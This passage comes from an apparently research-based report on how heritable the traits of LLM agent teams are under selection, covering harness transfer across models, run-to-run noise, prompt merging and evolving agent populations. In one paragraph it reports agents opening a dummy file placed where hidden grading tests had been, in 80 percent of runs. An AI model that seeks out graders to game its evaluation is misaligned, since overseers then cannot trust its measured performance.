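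Whether memory counts as inherited also depends on where the engineer keeps it. If each offspring team starts with a copy of its parent's notes, offspring can inherit the differences between parents. If all teams read and write one live store, each team's notes affect every other team's offspring as much as its own. The store is then part of the teams' common environment and makes them more alike. The company could still improve over time, but selection among its teams would contribute little.

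### Base models

The record usually names the base model in a single line. The trained model itself stays with its provider or in a separate file, and the provider may update or withdraw it. Many teams in a company may run on the same model, and selection then has no difference in base model to act on. But the model still affects what every other part of the team does.

Researchers have tested harnesses optimised for one model by running them unchanged on others. Most of these tests use a single agent and measure task success, so they are indirect evidence about team traits such as the review rate.

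In several tests, the benefit carried over to other models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness optimised with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points, with an average of 9.8. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness from GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0 to 73.8 percent. *HarnessNet* (2026) tested a multi-agent system on a text game about household tasks. The system's test score stayed about the same when researchers replaced its small base model with either of two others, one of them from a different family.

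Elsewhere the benefit depended heavily on the new model. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash improved GLM-5 by 17.3 points on coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 by 2.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 0.3. In the long-video tests by Chao and colleagues, the harness adapted to GPT-5.5 raised the accuracy of the small planner Qwen3.5-9B by 19.1 points over the starting harness but lowered that of the larger Qwen3.5-27B by 3.5. Gains also varied between harnesses on the same model. *AutoSaddler* (2026) used three methods to optimise harnesses with Claude Opus 4.6 and ran them on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, where they added 5.6, 1.4 and 0.2 points.

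A harness can help less even when only the model's reasoning setting changes. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 at "high" reasoning gained 7.3 points at that level but only 2.3 at the levels directly above and below. Its time and step limits suited the original level, and more attempts ran out of time at the higher one.

These tests compare one design with a baseline. Heritability concerns the differences among several designs, and Chao and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. They ran four harnesses with each of three planners and measured the percentage of questions about long videos that the system answered correctly:

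| Harness | With GPT-5.5 | With Qwen3.5-27B | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 66.2 | 53.9 | 22.8 |
| Adapted to GPT-5.5 | 77.3 | 50.4 | 41.9 |
| Adapted to Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6 | 65.2 | 35.5 |
| Adapted to Qwen3.5-9B | 67.7 | 57.0 | 51.1 |

Suppose the four harnesses are four parent teams running on GPT-5.5, and a company starts their offspring on Qwen3.5-27B. The slope of offspring on parents is −0.30, and the best parent has the worst offspring, so breeding from it would lower performance. If the offspring run on Qwen3.5-9B instead, the slope is 0.71. If the parents run on Qwen3.5-27B and the offspring on Qwen3.5-9B, it is about zero. Average performance also falls, from 70.7 for the parents on GPT-5.5 to 56.6 for the offspring on Qwen3.5-27B.

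Four designs are too few for a reliable estimate, and three of them were built to suit one model, which exaggerates the effect of changing the model. Still, the figures show how changing the model can reorder designs as well as shift their average.

One reason for the reordering is that the same component can help one model and hurt another. Chao and colleagues added a step in which the planner checks its evidence before answering, much like adding a reviewer. The step lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 21.9 points and Qwen3.5-9B's by 26.6, but raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 3.1. The test had only 32 questions, so the 3.1-point gain amounts to one question, though the two losses are much larger.

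A team's broad structure may survive a change of model better than its details do. In *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization*, five methods for building teams ranked in largely the same order on different models. *TCP-MCP* (2026) treats a team's prompts and communication network as a "genome". Some networks found with DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked well when reused with GPT-4.

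An engineer can also pass on a method for designing teams, in which case each team's structure forms again. *FlowSteer* (2026) trained a model to design workflows, froze it and used it with six other models. The frozen model improved the results of all six, because it uses feedback from each model to build a new workflow for that model.

### When the provider updates the model

Model updates can change a team's behaviour while every file stays the same. In *CoTrace* (2026), three versions of one model, from different stages of its training, solved 34.7, 24.7 and 36.7 percent of a set of software repairs in the same simple harness. The weakest version solved 35.0 percent with a harness adapted to it, so most of its apparent loss of ability came from a poor match between model and harness.

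When a team moves to a new model, engineers may have to rewrite its prompts to preserve its behaviour. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a move from GPT-4, which worked well with loosely worded prompts, to GPT-4.1, which needed more explicit ones. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. Prompts copied unchanged would have been less effective.

A prompt does not always need rewriting when it is moved to a new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved on the original. With the automatically rewritten prompts, the model declined more questions, and its accuracy fell on a second set of questions.

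A model update between generations can look like a response to selection, so a company should restart the parent teams from their records on the new model and measure both generations on it.

### Habits that no file describes

Some team traits are not recorded in any file. Cao, Mao and colleagues compared their system with a fixed team of a planner, a hardware researcher, an implementer and a profiler, who measured speed. The team lost a long time to one bug because the implementer had not arranged data in memory the way the researcher knew the chip required. The two agreed on everything they discussed, and no one else opened the implementer's code, although the whole team had permission to read it.

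No prompt told the members to avoid each other's code. Cao, Mao and colleagues trace the habit to role descriptions that kept each member to its own subject, prompts that had members answer questions but not start inquiries, and prose messages that encouraged agreement in general terms. If they are right, the habit would form again in any team with the same prompts and message tool. It would also be heritable if other teams had prompts that did not produce it. A habit that comes from an early accident, such as which member spoke first, would have to arise by chance again.

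### Expected heritability of each component

The ratings in the table below are inferences, since no study has measured the heritability of any of these components in agent teams. Each rating is for a team-level trait that depends mainly on the listed component, and it assumes that engineers copy the whole record. Variation between runs of the same configuration would lower all of the ratings.

| Component | What the record holds | What else shapes its effect | Differences between teams | Expected heritability, same model and tools | Expected heritability after a change of model |
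|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role structure | The full list of roles | The kind of task; which members the planner recruits | Small among teams optimised for the same work | High for which roles exist, lower for how often each one works | Fairly high |
| Prompts | Every word | The base model and the task | Large | Moderate to high | Uncertain, possibly negative |
| Local tools | Name, settings and often the program | How members use them | Moderate | High | Moderate |
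| Outside services | Name and settings only | The provider | Small, if teams use the same service | Moderate | Moderate to low |
| Protocol enforced by code | The program | The jobs and the members' knowledge | Large if only some teams have it | High for the enforced step | High for the enforced step |
| Protocol requested in a prompt | Every word | Whether the model follows it | Large | Moderate | Low to moderate |
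| Notes copied to each offspring | Every word, if the engineer includes them | Whether members read them; whether they are still true | Large | Moderate to high if members must read them, otherwise low | Moderate |
| One live store for all teams | Only its location | What other teams write | Small | Low | Low |
| Base model | Only its name | The provider's updates | Often none | Undefined if all teams share it, high if they differ | Does not apply |
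| Unwritten habits | Nothing directly | All of the above, and chance | Unknown | Low to moderate | Low |

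## How much does a team's behaviour change when the same configuration is run again?

An engineer could start the software team twice from the same record, with the same base model and jobs, and see it review 60 percent of its work in the first run and 75 percent in the second. Language models generate text partly at random, and one different message early on can lead a team to divide its work differently. Because both runs have the same record, an offspring team can't inherit the 15-point difference through the record.

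### A ceiling on heritability

Repeatability is the share of the measured variation in a trait that lies between configurations and not between repeated runs of one configuration:

repeatability = between-configuration variance / (between-configuration variance + within-configuration variance)

Suppose a company runs many configurations whose long-run average review rates have a variance of 1, in arbitrary units, and the runs of each configuration vary around its average with a variance of 3. Repeatability is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

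Suppose the company copies every record exactly and measures each parent and each offspring in one run. Parent and offspring share their configuration's average, which gives a covariance of 1. Their accidental deviations from that average are unrelated, so they add nothing to the covariance, but they add 3 to the parents' variance, making it 4. The slope of offspring on parent is therefore 1/4, the same as the repeatability. If engineers also edit the records in unrelated ways, the slope will usually be lower.

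The observed slope can exceed repeatability if parent and offspring share something besides the record, such as a strict department. This can also happen if offspring receive notes their parents wrote during a run, because those notes may preserve something that happened by chance in that run.

Averaging several runs of each parent team raises the ceiling, because accidental deviations partly cancel:

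| Runs averaged per parent team | Variance left from accidents | Highest slope to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Noise in the parents' measurements lowers the slope, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The configurations are the same in every row, and only the measurement quality differs. Averaging more runs of the offspring makes the estimate of the slope more precise but doesn't raise it, because noise in the offspring affects neither the covariance nor the parents' variance.

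Better measurement also improves selection, though by less than the table suggests. If the company breeds from the best fifth of its teams, the parents will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean of all its teams. With one run each, the standard deviation is 2 and heritability is 0.25, so the selection differential is 2.8 and the response is 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.70. With nine runs each, the standard deviation falls to 1.15 but heritability rises to 0.75, so the response is 1.21. Nine times as many runs therefore produce 73 percent more improvement.

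### How repeatable are single agents?

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured this ratio for single agents. Each agent had to find a suitable specialist model for a scientific task, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and write the code to run it. The researchers varied how much they told the agent, how it kept track of its reasoning, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer, its time limit and the size of its base model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks.

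On the three tasks where the specialist beat the agent's own base model, differences between configurations accounted for 39 percent of the variance in the scores of completed runs. Excluding runs that did little better than a trivial answer raised this to 46 percent. By the formula above, the heritability of the score would be at most about 0.4 if selection used one run per agent, and about 0.76 if it used the average of five.

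Those configurations were designed to differ more than a company's teams might. Some agents received a full recipe for the task, while others received only the task. On the galaxy task, agents with the recipe scored 0.753 at every time limit, the same as the specialist model, while most runs without it did no better than a trivial answer. The recipe removed the run-to-run noise but also the differences among the agents that had it.

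Different instructions in two records can also produce much the same behaviour. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the share of runs in which agents compared the answer with reference data rose only from 19 to 22 percent between the weakest and strongest instructions to verify. When the researchers gave agents a tool that scored the answer, that share roughly tripled at every strength of instruction. If reviewers in a team respond similarly, two records that differ only in how firmly they ask for review will give nearly the same review rate, leaving little between-configuration variance to inherit.

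Published reliability figures often use the same formula with tasks in place of configurations. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two search agents 64 times on each question of the GAIA benchmark. Between 30 and 77 percent of the variance lay between questions, depending on the agent and the difficulty level. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the figure for one agent was 78 percent, yet of the 24 tasks it solved at least once, it solved only 12 every time. These figures don't set an upper limit on heritability, because an agent that always solved the easy tasks and never the hard ones would reach 100 percent even if every other configuration did exactly the same.

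Noise matters less when the trait is an average over many jobs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of twelve combinations of model, supporting code and randomness setting ten times on 500 software repairs. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. One combination averaged 16 percent and another 64, so noise of this size would hardly affect a comparison between those two. However, it could easily hide a real two-point gap between similar teams or create a false one.

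How well behaviour repeats also depends on the trait measured, because an agent can reach the same result by different steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order in which an agent used its tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The inputs it gave those tools had a similarity of 0.69, and the final text was identical in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons. Vague requests lowered the first two figures to 0.79 and 0.52. Whether a coder sends its work to the reviewer before release depends on the order of steps, so it should repeat better than the text of the review.

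Engineers can also force agents to repeat the same steps in each run. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes code that checks each plan before the agent uses a tool and rejects any plan that lacks the required form. With this check, all four test conditions reached perfect measured reproducibility, and the agents succeeded more often.

### The same teams, collected twice

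Teams add a further source of variation because each member responds to what the others happen to do. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and file operation in 1,902 runs of coding teams, all using the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 27 configurations on each of two tasks, they collected ten runs, then ten more with identical prompts.

In the first task, each agent wrote some consecutive steps of a processing chain and had to agree with its neighbours on what to pass along. A configuration's average number of messages typically differed by about 7 percent between the two collections of runs, and no configuration differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. In the second task, the researchers divided one specification among the agents, who had to reassemble it without knowing who held which part. Of the 27 configurations,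 13 differed significantly between collections. One of these configurations averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other.

Destefanis and Aste attribute the contrast to the freedom the second task gives agents to choose how to organise. That would explain why single runs vary, but averages of ten independent runs should vary much less. The large number of significant differences suggests that the runs within a collection shared some unrecorded influence. The two collections overlapped in time, which rules out slow drift between distant dates. The cause might lie with the provider, whose systems, as the researchers note, can change while the model name stays the same.

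Shared influences of this kind limit how much averaging over runs can raise repeatability. The within-configuration variance in the earlier example was 3. Suppose 1 of that is common to all runs in a collection. Nine runs from one collection would then give a repeatability of 1/(1 + 1 + 2/9) = 0.45, compared with 0.75 for nine independent runs. Even a thousand runs from that collection would not raise it above 0.5. To exceed that limit, a company would need to spread its repeated runs over several occasions.

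Some emergent behaviour in these teams recurred reliably because the record's division of work produced it. On an eight-step invoice calculation, teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten. The agent responsible for tax had to pass on unrounded figures, and the agent that formatted the invoice had to round once at the end, but each knew only half of this convention. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and reconciled them. In the teams of eight, the agents discussed rounding in every run and never settled it. No single agent is responsible for the failure, but any offspring team with the same eight-way division should show it. A company that preferred the four-agent record would therefore be selecting on a heritable difference.

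Teams can also organise themselves the same way despite a difference in the record. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator. No communication hub formed around that agent, and in a repeat with stricter controls, teams with and without a named coordinator succeeded about equally often.

In that repeat, the researchers also measured something agents did without being prompted. They hid the tests that would grade the work and left a dummy file in their place, and an agent opened the dummy file in 80 percent of 244 runs. All the teams ran on the same model, which is the most likely source of this behaviour. If so, choosing among their configurations would do little to remove it.

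### Conventions that depend on group size

When agents settle on a shared convention, such as a name for something, the outcome could be an accident of who spoke first or a predictable result of the model. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a word, and both gain points if the words match. The population often converges on a common word without being told to. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that the population can favour particular words even when agents tested alone show no preference.

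Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how this depends on the number of agents. They tested eleven word pairs in populations that each used one of four models. Agents gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch and remembered their last five encounters. To run thousands of large populations, they read off each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory and simulated agents with those probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with games in which the models generated the answers.

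Interaction could amplify a slight preference until the population almost always followed it, create a preference among neutral agents, or reverse an existing one. In one such reversal, single agents on a Llama model favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Two records that differ only in the number of agents could therefore lead to different conventions.

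Larger populations were more predictable for almost every combination of model and words. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African" when tested alone, and the table gives the probability that a population of them settled on "African". The last column illustrates how repeatable the choice would be across this configuration and a hypothetical second one that is equally common in the company and leans just as strongly toward the other word.

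| Agents in the population | Probability of settling on "African" | Repeatability with a mirror-image configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a yes-or-no trait, the repeatability of two such configurations is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability in the middle column. With three agents, chance events early in the game mostly decide the outcome, so the chosen word would reveal almost nothing about the configuration. In a large population, these events cancel out and the group reaches the same word from many different starting points, much as the evolved cell groups returned to an even mix.

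The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for one pair of words on Llama, to about 10,000, for another pair on a Qwen model. Small agent teams may therefore settle on some conventions reliably and on others by chance. The conventions of large populations would be highly repeatable, but they could be inherited differences only if different configurations led to different conventions. When the options were "her" and "his", populations on two of the models settled on "her" and populations on the other two settled on "his". If a company ran all its large teams with the same model and size, they might all adopt the same word. These populations had only two options and no work to do, so real teams could become predictable at quite different sizes.

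### Coordination that depends on the prompt

Prompts can also change how a group coordinates. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents a game in which each agent proposed a number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

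Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The control groups received only the rules. The second condition also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality traits and values, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One measure of coordination was how much the current guesses of any three agents helped predict the group's next error. After correction for chance and for trends over time, this measure was about zero in the control and persona groups and clearly positive in the third condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents within a group also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently with the added instruction.

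The comparison with a control condition is good evidence that the prompt caused the difference in coordination. It does not measure how repeatable coordination is, because a large experiment can detect a difference that accounts for little of the variation. Suppose two conditions of 200 groups each differ on average by 0.4 standard deviations. This difference is four times its standard error, so it is highly significant, but the prompt would account for only 4 percent of the variance among the groups. If a company judged each configuration by one group, its choices would depend mostly on chance differences between groups.

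The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. A company that copied the groups that succeeded most often would therefore do little to favour one coordination style over another, even if the prompts passed that style on perfectly.

### General patterns and particular partners

An emergent trait may keep its general form from run to run but differ in detail. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same simulated society of 50 agents ten times. Each agent had a written persona and its own memory. The agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

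Across the ten runs, 32 of 37 measures of the whole society were stable by the researchers' criterion. In every run, the agents first contacted many others, and then most conversations died out while a few pairs kept talking. The average agent ended up with 3.2 lasting partners. With personas from a different collection, the average was 13, and with the original personas on the model Llama 4 Scout it was 2.6. The number of lasting partners thus seems to stay fairly steady within a configuration and to differ between configurations, as a heritable trait must.

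Which agents became partners was much less predictable. The number of pairs that lasted in at least four of the ten runs was 1.9 times what the agents' sociability would predict, but this excess appeared only in the original configuration. In ten runs with Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs recurred in three or more runs, against an expected 21.4, and none recurred in four. Similar personalities predicted partnerships poorly. Emotions early in a pair's contact were a better predictor, as pairs who expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours became lasting partners 1.24 times as often as the average pair. Those emotions depend partly on what the two agents happen to say when they meet, which the record does not determine.

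This suggests that an agent team's configuration would pass on how much members talk and how many partners each has more reliably than who works with whom. But a chance partnership could outlast the run if the agents write it down. Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents with very different personas. On personality tests, an agent with another's memory moved about 60 percent of the way toward that agent, slightly further than when the researchers swapped the persona prompts instead. When they swapped both memories and conversation histories in a society of agents and restarted it, each swapped agent behaved like the previous owner of its new memory from its next turn. All the swaps in the personality tests involved the same strongly authoritarian agent, so other personalities might be harder to override.

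If offspring teams start with copies of their parents' notes, some accidents of a parent's run become heritable. In the first example, the accidents had a variance of 3 and the heritability could not exceed 0.25. If the notes carried a third of that variance over in full to the offspring, the covariance between parent and offspring would rise from 1 to 2, and the slope of offspring on parent would be 2/4 = 0.5. An engineer who had estimated repeatability only from runs with empty memories would expect a weaker resemblance.

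## What do experiments on evolving AI agents show about inheritance?

Researchers have begun to breed AI agents, but nearly all of them breed single agents, usually by passing one prompt from parent to offspring. No experiment below compares a parent team with an offspring team, so any application of the results to teams is an inference. The experiments do show how much of a parent's behaviour survives copying, merging and rewriting, and which controls a researcher needs before calling a change inherited.

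### Copies that a model writes

A computer reproduces every character when an engineer copies a configuration file, but a language model that writes the copy itself can make mistakes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes models that write out a "genome", a program that produces a new model when it runs. The researchers followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes from each parent. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies. Every other genome contained an error that broke the program, such as a misspelt file name for the new model.

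No altered genome survived, so the lineage had no variation for selection to act on. The researchers then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which a computer copies but does not run. One offspring with an error in a comment ("ever" had become "evs.") could reproduce. All 20 of its children carried the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

An agent team's record probably tolerates errors better, since a prompt with a misspelt word usually still works. So if a model rewrites the record at each redeployment, more of its mistakes would pass to later teams, along with the rules the engineer wanted to keep.

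### How much does a child take from a donor?

Engineers may also want to combine the strengths of two agents. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) measured how well a language model does this in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*. Their agents all ran on the same small Gemini model and differed only in their one- or two-sentence prompts. Pairs of agents negotiated over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, each of which had to go entirely to one side.

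A merge starts from the prompt of one agent, the recipient, and is supposed to add some of the behaviour of another, the donor. The merging method receives three of the donor's replies but not its prompt. The requested dose is the fraction of the donor's behaviour that the child should take on.

To measure the result, Chong and colleagues put each agent through eight scripted situations, 24 times each, and then repeated the whole set. They recorded how often the agent claimed each of the three items and how often it accepted an offer. They then drew a line from the recipient's set of frequencies to the donor's, with the recipient at 0 and the donor at 1, and located the child on it. For a single frequency, the calculation is

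position = (child − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the recipient claims the patent 20 percent of the time and the donor 80 percent. A merge with a requested dose of 0.30 produces a child that claims it 44 percent of the time, which is 24/60 = 0.4 of the way from recipient to donor. The requested dose accounts for only 0.1 of that movement if the same method, with a requested dose of zero, produces a child that claims the patent 38 percent of the time, a position of 0.3. Without the zero-dose comparison, the merge would seem to have worked.

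Something similar happened when the model rewrote the whole prompt. At zero dose, the median child was already at 0.30. When the researchers removed the donor's replies, it was at 0.39. They attribute this shift to paraphrasing. A paraphrase that loses some of the recipient's peculiarities might well move the child closer to most other agents, whichever one is the donor.

Chong and colleagues therefore subtract the position of the zero-dose child. Their admission test accepts a merging method only if, in both sets of measurements, the lower confidence bound on the remaining movement is at least half the requested dose. The table gives results for 16 pairs of agents at a dose of 0.30, so the bound had to be at least 0.15.

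| Merging method | Median position at zero dose | Median extra movement | Lower bounds in the two sets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append short rules drawn from the donor's replies | 0 | +0.33 | 0.21 and 0.19 | Admitted |
| Rewrite, but keep all unreplaced wording | 0 | +0.40 | 0.23 and 0.21 | Admitted |
| Append the donor's replies word for word | 0 | +0.35 | 0.17 and 0.11 | Undetermined |
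| Rewrite freely | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.05 and 0.06 | Rejected |

Three of the eight test situations were the ones the donor's pasted-in replies had answered, so the children could have matched the donor there just by quoting. But they also moved toward the donor by 0.18 in the other five situations, so they were not merely quoting. The result still varied too much between the two sets of measurements for the method to pass the test.

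With methods that append text, the requested dose had little effect on how much the child changed. Appended rules moved the child by 0.33 whether the researchers asked for 0.15 or 0.30, probably because the first rule caused most of the change. Engineers can use this method to pass on a behaviour, but they can't easily control how much of it the child takes.

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) suggests that free recombination is also weak outside negotiation. In this study, a language model proposed equations to fit scientific data. Showing the model successful earlier equations did no better than asking it afresh. The median error was 0.045 with the earlier equations and 0.049 without them, and each method found 16 exact solutions. When the researchers told the model to combine the best parts of several parent equations, the median error rose to 0.200. Useful terms survived only weakly from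 one generation to the next. The quality of a run's first proposals, made before any parent existed, predicted almost perfectly whether the run would succeed.

For agent teams, these results favour adding a rule to an existing record over asking a model to write a new record inspired by two old ones. To find out what a team inherited from a donor team, an engineer would also need a zero-dose team for comparison, whose record the same model has rewritten without taking anything from the donor. If the team with donor material and the zero-dose team both review 70 percent of their work, the donor contributed nothing to that rate.

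Changes are harder to transfer between whole teams than between single prompts. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a change useful in one lineage may rely on roles or interfaces that another lacks. For example, a rule that sends risky changes to a security specialist has no effect in a team without one.

### Improvement without inheritance

Chong and colleagues then tested whether the results of single merges predicted what happened over many generations. They kept a population of 12 negotiators for 40 generations. In each generation they added two children and removed two agents, with the lowest scorers most likely to be removed. Agents were scored in matches against one another, which cannot show whether the whole population is improving, so the researchers also tested every agent against six unchanged founders.

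Even this measure can rise just from removing weak founders, which moves the average toward the best founder's score. Chong and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the final average beat the best founder's score of 0.771.

The researchers ran each method three times. With free rewriting, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.738, but no run beat the best founder. With appended rules, it rose from 0.65 to 0.850, and all three runs beat the best founder. So did all three runs with pasted replies, the method whose verdict was undetermined. When the researchers repeated the inheritance test on children from these runs, appended rules moved the children toward their donors by 0.19, while free rewriting moved them by 0.00. Free rewriting also left the children's scores unchanged on average, so the rise in its average score came from removing weaker agents.

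The best founder's score, which served as the bar, was noisy. It ranged from 0.737 to 0.880 across runs when the researchers used only the six matches per founder from a single run, so they pooled 54 matches for each founder. One of the appended-rule runs would have failed if judged against its own run's founders. The contrast between the methods is clear, but its size may not hold elsewhere because the experiment used only three runs per method, one model and one game.

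Reliable inheritance allowed selection to work in the successful populations, but selection also removed much of their variation. By generation 40, five to ten of the 12 agents in each run with appended text were copies of another agent, compared with one to three under free rewriting.

A company can apply the same standard to its teams by restarting the best original team from its record and measuring it on the same jobs as the new teams. Until the new teams beat it, a rising average over several rounds of redeployment is weak evidence of inheritance.

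### Rewriting has a direction of its own

A language model that rewrites a prompt favors some changes over others, whereas evolutionary models often treat mutations as random. This bias can shift a whole population even without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for it.

Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts. For 25 rounds, they solved arithmetic problems such as the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. The other had no penalty for wrong answers, but each token (a short piece of text) an agent wrote cost one unit. An agent that wrote the usual 310 tokens lost about 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

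The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one. They picked a parent at random from the five most profitable agents and asked the model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". They did not give the agents or the rewriting model the market's rules. In a neutral condition without money, they removed two random agents per round and picked their replacements' parents at random. They ran each condition ten times.

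| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of agents in the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral populations, which evolved without selection. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.117; 0.039 before correction). But ten runs can easily miss a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out a bias in the rewriting. Token use rose along with accuracy, as expected if the model tends to make prompts more elaborate.

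Comparing only the first and last rounds would overstate the effect of selection in the first market and understate it in the second. Accuracy in the first market rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral populations. In the second market, it fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below them. The neutral control is imperfect for the first market, because only about 19 agents per run needed replacing there, compared with 50 in the neutral condition. Less rewriting should have led to less drift.

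Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which the receiver of a gift gets twice what the giver gives up. After each of ten generations, the better half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while GPT-4o societies grew less trusting. As Pilgrim and colleagues note, the design cannot separate the effect of selection from each model's tendency to rewrite strategies in one direction.

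Heritability cannot be estimated within a society either, because all six newcomers read the same six strategies. They therefore have the same parents, and the slope of the parent-offspring regression is undefined. A company that gives every new team the same collection of its best prompts would have the same problem.

In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), language models rewrite programs repeatedly without selection, to see where rewriting alone leads and whether the programs become more alike. A model that made every team's prompts more cautious would cause transmission bias, and one that made them more alike would lower heritability. A neutral line of teams, like the randomly chosen controls in the microbe experiments, would reveal either effect. Its parents would be picked at random, and the same model would rewrite their records.

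### Selecting one trait moves another

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market did not select for or against accuracy. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral condition (0.78), so selection had not created it. Pilgrim and colleagues call such pairs correlated traits. The link also appears in the evolved prompts. Survivors of the token market had prompts with phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while survivors of the accuracy market had prompts with instructions to work step by step.

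The effect on the unselected trait can be calculated in the same way as an ordinary response to selection:

change in trait B = (slope of offspring's B on parents' A) × selection differential for A

Suppose a company copies the teams that release changes fastest. If, for every hour a team is faster than average, its offspring review 10 percentage points less of their work than average, then copying teams that are two hours faster lowers the average review rate by 20 points, even if nobody prefers careless teams. A correlation between speed and low review rates among the parent teams suggests this could happen, but the size of the drop depends on the slope relating parents' speed to their offspring's review rate. If the fast teams were fast only because they had easy jobs that month, their offspring would be neither faster nor less careful than average.

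*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies similar accounting to the training of a single model. It treats the model's possible answers as the population and uses the Price equation to estimate how a trait of those answers will change from one training stage to the next. The researchers then check the estimates against fresh samples of answers. This selection happens within the base model before any team exists, so it would affect every team that runs on that model.

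Strong selection on cost also narrowed the agents' ancestry. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. Chance alone also eliminates lineages. The neutral populations kept an average of 6.7 of their 20 founding lineages, but no single founder's line took over in any of those runs. A company that copies only its cheapest teams could lose its other lineages in the same way.

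Pilgrim and colleagues tracked descent but did not report a slope of offspring on parents, so their results show a response to selection without measuring heritability. Their agents also never communicated. In a team, the link between speed and review could depend on how the planner, coder and reviewer work together, and might be weaker or stronger than within one model.

### Separating what each parent contributes

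Parents and offspring can resemble each other because they share surroundings, and agents that learn can come to resemble each other through experience. The experiment in *Machine Zygote* (Saad Saoud, 2026) rules out both explanations. Its agents are simulated two-wheeled machines, not language models. Each inherits 102 numbers, which a fixed program uses to build a controller. The experimenter then freezes the controller so that the machine can't learn, and measures how each newborn machine moves in identical surroundings.

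Saad Saoud made four founders and crossed each with every other and with itself, in both orders, for 16 combinations with 40 offspring each, or 640 in total. For nearly every number on its list, an offspring received a slightly altered copy from one parent or the other at random. Differences between rows of the table of crosses reflect the first parent's effect, and differences between columns reflect the second's. Both parents significantly affected five of the six traits, including speed and turning. The exception was how long a machine took to recover from a disturbance, which was also the hardest trait to measure.

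A further test came closer to proving causation. Saad Saoud took 60 offspring of founders A and B and rebuilt each with the same random choices but with one parent replaced by another founder, so any change in behaviour had to come from the replaced parent. For the same five traits, replacing either parent changed behaviour more than redrawing the random mutations did.

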